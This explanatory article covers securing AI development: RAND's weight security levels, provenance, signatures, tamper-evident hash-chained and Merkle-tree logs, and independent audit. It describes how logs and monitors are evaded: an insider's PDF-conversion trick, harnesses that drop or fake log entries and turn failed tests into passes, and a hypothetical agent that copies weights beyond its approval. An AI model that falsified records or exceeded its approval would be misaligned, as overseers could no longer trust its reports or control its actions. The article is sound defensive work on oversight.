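# Securing AI development: activity logs, provenance, test evidence and independent audit

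## What has to be protected in AI development, and what records can show

Securing AI development means protecting the data, code, models and test results a company produces while building an AI system, and keeping records that let other people check what the company did. These records help people work out afterwards whether an intruder got past the locks and passwords protecting a model, which data went into the model, and whether the safety tests ran as the company reported.

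A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are usually the most valuable single thing to protect. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers without paying for the training and without the restrictions the company placed on it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them), have good reason to guard their weights. But an attacker, or the developer itself, can also do a great deal of damage without touching the weights.

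A hypothetical developer trains one model on a dataset in eight parts. It gathered parts 1 to 6 from the web and bought parts 7 and 8 from a supplier. Every few days, the training run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. The run ends with a final model in four files. A safety team then makes 300 attempts to get the model to do something it should refuse, such as writing malicious software, and counts how many succeed. The developer's engineers use the model for some weeks before any customer does.

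### From data collection to release

Problems with data can arise before training begins. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on Google's practice, begins with poisoning, in which someone corrupts data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An outsider can do this before the data is collected or while the developer copies it in. A supplier can also poison the data, or deliver something other than what the contract describes. During cleaning and labelling, a malicious worker or a bug in a labelling program can mislabel examples. Datasets also change as staff clean, copy and extend them, often without assigning a new version number. The dataset used in training may therefore differ from the one the company's lawyers approved, even if nobody lied about it.

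Ordinary software is built by a script, so a programmer who finds a mistake can fix it and rebuild the program at little cost. Large models are rarely trained this way. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a series of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records. Because training is so expensive, many tools also let staff add new data or code to a run already under way. An insider could use this access to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, and an engineer could load the wrong file by mistake. The software libraries that do the computing may also have flaws, and a developer that starts from another company's model inherits whatever anyone put into it earlier.

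Each checkpoint is another copy that needs guarding, and a late one may be nearly as valuable to a thief as the final model. Checkpoints are also hard to inspect, because nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, and testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If someone swapped one of the four final files for a doctored version, the model might well pass a casual check. A careless deletion can also remove the one checkpoint that would have shown when a fault entered the model.

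*Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns of tampering and of biased performance metrics at the testing stage. It is part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), published by the American research organisation RAND. Tampering comes from intruders and insiders, but the developer may also bias the results itself because it wants to release its product. For example, it can test one checkpoint and ship a later one, or dismiss an embarrassing result as a technical fault.

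Many companies then use a model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the privileged jobs that such models may do, including AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. A model has something close to an employee's access when it does this work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. It can delete, alter or leak things by mistake or in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, and the breaches of test environments in 2026 showed that this danger is real. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that internal models might run with fewer safety constraints than released ones, though it calls this speculative because outsiders cannot see how companies run them. That lack of visibility is better established. Once a product is public, users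 complain and researchers probe it, whatever the company chooses to disclose. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal use produces no such signals, and regulators cannot independently find out which systems exist or how a company uses them.

Once a model is released, everyone has access to it, including people who try to reconstruct it or its training data by sending it large numbers of queries. Customers who receive the four files, or access to a service that runs them, also want to check that the model is the one the safety team tested.

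### Hashes, signatures and other records

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. When training ends, the invented developer computes a hash for each of the final model's four files. Anyone who later holds the files can repeat the computation and compare the results. The British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners from other countries in 2023. The guidelines advise developers to compute and share hashes or signatures as soon as the model is trained. A hash first computed a week later would not reveal any tampering that happened during that week.

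An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash stored next to it. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the developer can use a secret key to create a digital signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file. This protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret. Neither a matching hash nor a valid signature is evidence that the model was sound to begin with, since a developer can unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

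An activity log is a time-ordered record of what people, programs and agents did in a system, for example that a particular account copied file 2 to a particular laptop at 02:10. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what happened to it. For the invented model, it would contain the hashes of the eight dataset parts, the version of the training code, and every step from raw text to final weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues want developers to capture provenance at each transformation, so that after an attack on the training platform they can quickly tell which models need analysis and retraining.

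An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made, tested or ran something, for example that the model with these four hashes went through 300 attempts under a stated set-up. The signature establishes who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but an audit is needed to check whether the statement is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. It may involve verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. An auditor of the invented developer would verify that the 300 attempts took place as described, and might evaluate whether 300 attempts of that kind were a sensible test.

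### Why a good record does not stop a theft

Some controls prevent harm. For example, RAND recommends separating training environments from other systems and giving each person only the access their job requires. Other controls detect harm. Staff can watch the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, for unusual changes that may point to poisoned data. A record kept as evidence lets someone who was not present check a claim later, but it does not by itself prevent or detect harm. The same log may feed an alarm now and an investigation later, but someone has to build the alarm and check it.

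The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows the difference. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged employees' network activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive, and both automated tools and human analysts regularly reviewed badge and login data. Ding nevertheless began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them, which helped him evade immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had moved more than 1,000 files. In December 2023 Google noticed a separate upload and questioned him, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all copies of what he held. Google did not search his network history until around 29 December, after it learned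 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The search found the earlier uploads, which had begun nineteen months before.

A jury convicted Ding on fourteen counts in January 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Ding took the designs of the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Google could reconstruct the theft from the history, but the history did not stop any files from leaving. A better alarm would have shortened the delay, perhaps by more than a year. But an alarm triggered by an upload goes off after the first file has gone, and a thief needs only one successful copy of a model's weights. Preventing that copy requires a control that blocks the transfer. How strong the control must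 be depends on the attacker, and RAND has a five-level scale for this that runs from amateurs to the most capable states.

An accurate log can also be misleading. On three days in December 2023, Google's entry system correctly recorded a scan of Ding's badge at his American office, but a colleague had scanned it for him while he was in China. Investigators learned this from an independent record, the camera footage at the door.

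Some of what a developer wants to protect, such as private conversations, never enters a logged system, so even a complete record of file access would not show it. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder that the company had found plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) cites camera footage showing him near the room on several dates. These are allegations, and the law presumes him innocent. OpenAI has stated that nobody took weights, source code or customer data. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing the authorities have released indicates what the device captured.

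### The case for keeping records, and what they cost

If records do not stop thefts, the argument for them rests largely on who holds the evidence. The developer has the data, the checkpoints and the test results, while users, insurers and the wider public bear much of the risk and can examine very little of this material. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that outsiders struggle to verify developers' claims and that independent auditors could help with the incentive problems in self-reporting. Brundage and colleagues argue more sharply that a developer has a conflict of interest because it competes on capability and speed while judging whether its own product is too risky to release. Its safety staff may also face pressure to narrow a test or sign off early.

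Self-reporting fails most clearly in a dispute. Suppose the invented developer announces that 3 of 260 valid attempts succeeded, a rate of 1.2 per cent. A former employee objects that the team made 300 attempts and discarded 40 as technical faults, and that 6 of those 40 had succeeded, which would make the rate 9 in 300, or 3 per cent. Both may be sincere, and the developer can't settle the dispute by repeating its figure. Transcripts of the 40 discarded attempts, which record the model's full inputs and outputs, would probably settle it quickly, but only if the developer had kept them and outsiders had some reason to believe that nobody had edited them.

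Brundage and colleagues think publishing everything would not solve the problem, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would prefer auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions. Several of them work at organisations that test or assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so the proposal would enlarge their own field. Their reasoning about who holds the evidence stands despite this interest, and there is some support for their claim that outside checks find problems. The paper cites testing by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. It is much less clear how often this happens and how much it reduces harm.

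Audits and record-keeping take money and time. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to cost more the more confidence it is meant to give, and they expect automation to lower that price without eliminating it. If only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the expense, which gives careless competitors an advantage. Delay is harder to quantify. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that people who upload models to Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing them, seldom use its signing feature, probably because managing keys is tedious and signing slows the upload. They also think that human review after every change to a dataset could be too expensive or infeasible. If engineers work around a rule, the record will have gaps, which can be worse than having a less detailed record that everyone keeps.

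Logging also reduces privacy. The badge scans and logins that Google could have used to track Ding were recorded for every other employee as well, and a log of prompts contains whatever users typed. NCSC and CISA advise developers to log such inputs for audit and investigation, but only in line with data protection requirements.

Finally, the records themselves are worth stealing. NCSC and CISA count logs and assessments among the assets a developer must protect, including what the assessments reveal about unsafe capabilities and failure modes. In the invented run, the transcripts of the 9 successful attempts are the best evidence for an auditor, but each also shows a working way to get the model to write malicious software. Each additional person who receives a copy to check increases the risk of a leak.

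## Security levels: matching protection to the attacker

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to keep out, because rules that stop a careless employee will not stop a foreign intelligence service, and rules strict enough to stop an intelligence service make everyday research slow and expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual terms for this decision. It describes five classes of attacker and a security level to match each, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably withstand criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not a capable state.

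The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It does not address poisoned data or doctored files, so a developer could reach a high level and still release a model with a backdoor.

### How RAND set the levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at frontier developers and specialists in insider threats. They compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. These range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery and an armed break-in. Some attacks cost very little. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. They looked for a real case of each vector, and where they found none, they kept the vector only if several experts vouched for it.

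Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with basic protection. These scores largely determined the security level at which defences against a vector begin. For example, they begin at SL3 if the vector scored above 1 for criminal gangs but not for weaker attackers. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state attackers, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

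Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives a few of the additions.

| Level | Attacker | Added protection for the weights | Added records and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, best-effort encryption | An access log, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres | Logs of all sensitive interactions, tracking of weight copies, mandatory external reviews |
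| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, narrow software interfaces, approval by several people | Automated anomaly detection, a software inventory, break-in tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption while the model runs | Logs protected in hardware, build standards for all software, trial thefts of the weights |
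| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware | Supervision of everyone with physical access, a search for unknown flaws |

At SL2, the hypothetical developer would remove its four model files from engineers' laptops and track every copy on its network. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at this level. At SL3, engineers could no longer copy the files freely. They would send requests to a small program that runs the model and returns the result, and they would need a colleague's approval for anything more sensitive.

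SL4 adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If the four files total 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. Hardware that passes only 100 kilobytes a second would extend that to about 230 days, giving the security team far longer to notice. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work.

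Logging also changes as the levels rise. At SL1, logs may go unread until something goes wrong. By SL3, people and programs monitor them continuously, and at SL4, hardware protects them against an intruder who controls the ordinary software. A later section explains how to design the logs.

All these protections can fail because of one oversight. If someone leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can take that copy and avoid the other defenses. For the same reason, heavy spending on software security does not make up for an unguarded door or an employee who takes bribes.

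RAND's 2026 lifecycle guide fills a gap in the scale by covering tampering. For the testing phase, it calls on developers to check the model code and test datasets for unauthorised changes, and to try breaking into the test environment. The invented developer would compare the hashes of its test prompts with those of the approved versions before starting the 300 attempts. The guide arranges its controls by phase of development instead of by attacker, so the developer must still work out how strong each check must be against a particular attacker.

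### Know-how is harder to contain than a file

A rival may not need the weights if it learns how to train an equally good model. In July 2026, RAND extended the scale to this problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels for protecting the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Such knowledge is very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

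An output limit that can delay the theft of 2 terabytes for months does not prevent the theft of a few lines of code. Insights are in documents, chat messages, screens and people's heads, and an employee can accidentally reveal one in a brief conversation. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated getting insights through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. Ding also stole insights, taking designs but no model weights.

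The main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person learns only the parts of a project they need for their work. The first two levels require little beyond good corporate practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect insider threats. At the top two, developers may need isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the rules for insights to hurt productivity more than the equivalent rules for weights, because they constantly restrict what people may say to each other. A developer can protect the two assets at different levels, for example its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

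### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings, chips and staff

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable with existing products. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an opponent equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It adapts 43 controls from ten families in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

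The draft contains only measures that take years to prepare. Chipmakers must build in security features before they finalise a processor's design, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation. Shielded rooms and a vetting programme also take a long time to set up. The task force wants developers to have these measures in place early enough that they could switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

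Under the draft, all work on the most dangerous models takes place on a network with no outside connection. The network contains "weight enclaves", even more isolated areas that hold the weights and run only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone enters the protected rooms.

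The draft has few record-keeping requirements so far. NIST's catalogue has a family of controls for audit and accountability, but none of the draft's 43 controls comes from that family. Thiergart and colleagues expect to draw most of the remaining controls from existing high-security standards. The draft requires tamper-evident logs of the checks that confirm each chip is running approved code. It also requires developers to record which version of their screening software examined each batch of outside data. With that record, the invented developer would know whether to scan parts 7 and 8 again if it later bought a better detector.

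Outside audit is even weaker, because the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The task force considers it an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, covers the computing environment, including the difficulty of tracking where data came from. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft is voluntary and leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to a related initiative. One of the gaps is protection against eavesdropping on the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely require enough of this protection outside classified sites.

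### The levels developers have reached

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below security level 3 (SL3). Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. The difference matters because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. Both accounts rely on the same newspaper report, so their agreement adds no evidence.

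The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It cites a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model on limited release. Gaining access to a model is less serious than stealing its weights, but RAND had listed vendor access among its supply-chain attacks two years earlier.

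Developers' published policies mostly describe what they intend to do once their models become more dangerous. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, reviewed some of these plans in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It points out that Google DeepMind intended to use SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, but expresses doubt that it was on track to do so in time. That assessment concerns an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since revised several times. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

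There is no official test for SL3. RAND explicitly offers its lists of controls as guidance, not as a compliance regime, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about a borderline company. Certification would need someone to run it, and RAND describes several candidates in a separate study, including a government regulator for high-risk developers, a federal programme that approves government suppliers, and an industry consortium. It also considers letting companies regulate themselves with more government help.

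### Expert judgement, daily use and the cost of isolation

The levels are based largely on expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 vectors, and the published scores are a rough centre of their views, not a calculated average. The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but completely disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scores also describe attacks on a company with basic protection, so they do not measure how often an attack succeeds once the SL4 controls are in place, which a developer paying for SL4 would most want to know.

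RAND replies that relying on known attacks would be worse. States keep their best methods secret, and many of their operations go undiscovered for years, so a count of public cases would understate the danger. The researchers also discarded any expert claim that conflicted with a documented attack. This is a fair defence of using experts, but it supports the ordering of the levels more than it supports a promise that SL4 will hold. To get better evidence, Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems with the methods a rival state would use.

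The 2024 scores will also become outdated. Nevo expects AI to give poorly funded attackers abilities that once required a large organisation. A gang that uses AI to find new software flaws may no longer fit the class SL3 was designed for.

SL5 faces a more basic difficulty, because a model that serves the public has to be connected to outside users. The limit of 100 kilobytes a second in the earlier example allows about 100,000 characters of plain text a second, which is enough for a research group but far too little for a popular product. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such limits work only when the weights are much larger than the output that must leave. They suggest sending out only final answers or summaries, and design mainly for a company whose most valuable models do AI research internally. This approach may make SL5 attainable for models that the public never uses, but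 outsiders would have little chance to examine those models.

Isolation makes even internal work harder. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves and acknowledges that training one model across several sites may become infeasible. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces reduce the need for such access, since many researchers need only a model's answers. The draft also lets AI systems run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves without waiting for a full human review of the code.

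Nevo argues that companies will not pay for all this on their own, because outsiders bear part of the harm from a theft and, as with audits, careful companies can fall behind careless ones. He wants the US government to spend the next two to three years developing the necessary tools, without yet requiring anyone to use them. He also recommends small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones, so that engineers can learn which controls work and how much they slow people down. Government-owned SL5 data centres would come after both, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

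## Activity logs and how to make tampering visible

All of RAND's security levels include some kind of log, but a list of who opened which file does little to help reconstruct a training run. Someone investigating the hypothetical developer's model may also need to know which code and data went into it, whether anyone added data halfway through, and why 40 test attempts did not count. The developer has to decide in advance to log these details, because it may be unable to recover them later.

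### What to log

The log should cover every attempt to read, copy or change the weights and the eight dataset parts, including attempts that the system refused. For each change to code or settings, it should include the file's hash before and after. For each training launch, it should record which data, code and starting checkpoint the run used, and then every copy and deletion of the checkpoints that follow. Test runs should have an entry when they start as well as when they finish, because otherwise a team could drop a bad run without leaving a trace. The log should also include each approval, with the exact action approved, and every command an AI agent runs. The developer should also log changes to the logging itself, such as an administrator switching it off for an hour.

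Each entry has the same fields. Suppose that an engineer in the invented run asks an agent to copy the final model's four files to the test server, and the agent copies one of them to a laptop instead. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry 5 |
|---|---|
| When | 12 May, 02:10:07 UTC |
| Who | Agent "copy-helper", version 3.1, session 8841 |
| On whose authority | Engineer 212, under approval 118: "copy files 1 to 4 to the test server" |
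| What | Copy file 2 from the weight store to laptop 17 |
| Which version | Final model, file 2, hash beginning 9c41 |
| Result | Allowed; 500 gigabytes copied |
| Written by | The weight store |

An investigator can see from this entry alone that the copy went beyond the approval and that the weight store should have refused it.

*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) with co-authors from OpenAI, AWS and Okta, sets a similar minimum for agent logs. They must record the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision on it, the time, and an identifier that links related events. They must also record any risk assessment behind the decision and any later withdrawal of access. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the minimum fields in the draft's September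 successor include the action but not details such as the recipient of an email. An entry for the invented run could therefore meet that minimum by stating that the agent copied file 2, without mentioning the laptop.

Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for agents and tests it on synthetic incidents. Searches by field for entries about safety rules or delegated tasks returned only relevant results. In searches of unstructured text, just 1.3 per cent of the results were relevant for safety rules and 7.7 per cent for delegation. The entries also list the documents an agent had read before it acted, which helps an investigator find a malicious instruction hidden in one of them. The entries omit the model's reasoning, partly because the model's provider may forbid customers to log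 it. A frontier developer running its own model does not face that restriction.

### Chaining the entries together

Anyone with administrator rights can edit an ordinary log file. To make edits visible, the logging system can link each entry to the one before it. It computes a hash of entry 1, then hashes entry 2 together with the hash of entry 1, and so on:

h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1, entry 2)
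h3 = hash(h2, entry 3)

Suppose someone changes "laptop 17" to "test server" in entry 5 of an eight-entry log. The stored h5 no longer matches the entry. If they replace h5, h6 no longer matches, because the system calculated it from the old h5. They have to recompute h6, h7 and h8 as well.

An attacker with enough access can rewrite the whole log and recompute its hashes, and the forged chain will then pass every internal check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses such a chain and acknowledges this weakness. Detecting the rewrite requires a copy of the latest hash that the attacker cannot reach, so the developer needs to give that hash, h8, to someone outside its control.

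Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 5 leads to h8, an auditor has to work through everything after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that an auditor might need 800 megabytes of data to confirm one randomly chosen entry in a chain of 80 million.

### Proving one entry with a hash tree

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes the proof much shorter. The system hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. In the tree below, N5 is the hash of entry 5, and N5-6 is the hash of N5 and N6 together.

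```
                     root
               /              \
           N1-4                N5-8
          /    \              /    \
      N1-2      N3-4      N5-6      N7-8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     N1  N2    N3  N4    N5  N6    N7  N8
```

An auditor already holds the root and wants to confirm that entry 5 is in the log. The developer sends the entry and three hashes: N6, N7-8 and N1-4. The auditor then takes these steps:

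1. Hash entry 5 to get N5.
2. Hash N5 with N6 to get N5-6.
3. Hash N5-6 with N7-8 to get N5-8.
4. Hash N1-4 with N5-8 and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, the log contained exactly this entry when the developer computed the root. The auditor can check this without reading the other seven entries.

If someone has changed "laptop 17" to "test server", step 1 produces a different N5. That changes N5-6, N5-8 and the final result, which no longer matches the auditor's root. The forger can't choose other values for the three hashes to restore the match without breaking the hash function. A mismatched root shows that the log has changed, but not where. If the auditor also kept a copy of the original tree, they can compare it with the new one from the top down and find the altered entry in three steps, through N5-8 and N5-6 to N5.

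Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of eight entries has three hashes (2³ = 8), and one for a billion entries has about 30 (2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion). Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million entries. It handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, and about six times as many when other hardware did the signing.

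Trees also let an auditor check that a developer has only added to its log. Suppose the auditor received N1-4 as the root when the log had four entries. The developer now sends N5-8, and the auditor hashes it together with N1-4, putting N1-4 first. If this gives the new root, the first four entries have not changed. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies both kinds of proof for logs of any length. It also specifies one marker to put in front of entries and another to put in front of joined hashes before hashing, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

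### Giving the root to outsiders

Laurie and colleagues designed their logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If an issuer gives an impostor a certificate for someone else's site, the impostor can pose as that site. Under their design, issuers submit certificates to public logs, browsers reject any certificate without a log's signed promise to include it, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs do not prevent bad certificates, but site owners can use them to find out about them. The 2013 specification is now obsolete, but the approach has spread. According to *Right to History* (2026), it protects billions of certificates, and other projects have applied it to directories of encryption keys and to software packages in the Go language.

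An AI developer can't publish its log in this way because the entries are confidential, but it can publish the root, which discloses none of them. However, the developer then has no equivalent of the site owners, who each have a reason to check the log. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident, since a dishonest operator can safely alter any entry it knows nobody will check. Someone outside the developer therefore has to hold the roots and regularly demand proofs for entries the developer did not choose.

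Bindschaedler and colleagues posted their roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Posting one root for every 100 entries cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Logging itself added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. In their tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm. They consider a blockchain worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral outsider. A developer that already has an auditor could send the auditor each root instead.

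An intruder who takes over the logging machine can rewrite everything logged since the last root hash was sent out, so sending one every hour leaves up to an hour of entries exposed. Nobody can rely on anything the machine logs after the takeover.

### What the mathematics cannot catch

A hash chain protects false log entries as well as true ones. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to the harness, then made it leave a model reply out of the log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

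Reading the log more carefully helps only a little. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and mixed the altered logs with the originals. The best AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people did worse, flagging 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the originals.

An event that never enters the log causes the same problem. The copying agent might make two approved copies and log both, or it might also make an unapproved third copy and leave it out. The log is identical in both cases, so no analysis of the log alone can tell them apart. Zhao uses this to prove that a log written only by the agent and its operators can never confirm a claim such as "a person approved every copy". Disproving the claim is easier, since it takes only one documented copy and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include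 it.

The remedy is a second record, written by something the agent cannot avoid or control. In the hypothetical run, the network equipment could count the data leaving the weight store, and the developer could compare that count with the log. This could reveal transfers missing from the log and logged transfers that the network never carried. Dai and colleagues tested this approach by recording all traffic between the harness and the model. Using rules fixed in advance, their checks found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no invented material in 84 unaltered logs. The checks also found a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, which had left out tool calls the model made in 19 of 28 runs even though its logs looked complete.

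A result can also be falsified before it reaches either record. In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model or the log received the result, so both the log and the recorded traffic contained the false result. The sandbox had separately logged each test program's exit code, which exposed all 11 cases. Developers should therefore log an action where it takes effect as well as where the agent reports it. These results come from coding tasks of seven minutes or less, and nobody has shown that the method works as well over weeks of training.

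People who run the log of their own work can alter both its contents and its settings. Administrators of the training system should therefore have no power to change its logs, and a separate team or an outsider should hold a copy. Dai and colleagues found that an outside company, the model provider, already had copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and that these matched the second record byte for byte. A frontier developer is its own model provider, however, so it needs someone else to hold a copy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company now signs all internal token traffic, the text passing into and out of its models, and that this has caught one rare, harmless glitch. The signatures make corrupted traffic easier to notice, but they do not give outsiders a copy.

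Shared accounts can also make it unclear who took an action. In a teaching example, Zhao describes a mail gateway that records four emails from an agent's account when the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Each person and agent needs a separate login, and the gateway has to record which one sent each message, because better hashing would not identify the sender.

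A dishonest developer could also keep two versions of its log, one with the laptop in entry 5 and one without. It could give the auditor the root of one and a regulator the root of the other, and every proof each received would check out. The auditor and regulator would discover the fraud if they compared roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors pass roots to one another, or that the operator publish each root where everyone sees the same value. Their method still depends on at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt.

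### Tracing an action back to a person

When an agent works under an engineer's login, the log attributes its actions to the engineer. This was always careless, but it matters more now that people increasingly rely on models to write high-stakes code, as Anthropic notes. IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues that agents are ordinary workloads (running programs) and that existing identity standards can already give each one its own credentials. The name in the log should come from those credentials. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, describes a commercial system in which the server determines the agent's identity from its login and overrides any different name the agent gives.

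An agent's identity alone does not explain why it acted. If an engineer gives a task to one agent, which hands part of it to a second, a log entry naming only the second is of little use. A separate IETF draft on audit architecture finds that existing systems often log isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by including the hash of the first agent's entry in the second agent's entry, so that an investigator can follow the links back to the engineer.

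For each code change, the developer needs to know which agent and model version wrote it, who set the task, who or what reviewed it, and the hash of the exact text the reviewer approved. Without that hash, an agent could get approval for one version and submit another.

Approvals also need an independent record. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that grants permissions has no matching grant. The confirmation shows only that the window registered something under the user's account. Zhao prefers approvals that cover a defined batch, because people asked to approve every action separately may click without reading. Approval 118, for example, covers four named files and one destination.

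Even perfect records don't establish who is to blame, because an approval does not prove that the person understood what they were approving. When one agent writes thousands of lines of code and another reviews them, the engineer may have done little more than set the task. The log can show that the copying agent exceeded its approval, but not whether the fault lies with the engineer, the team that configured the agent or the people who run the weight store.

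### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

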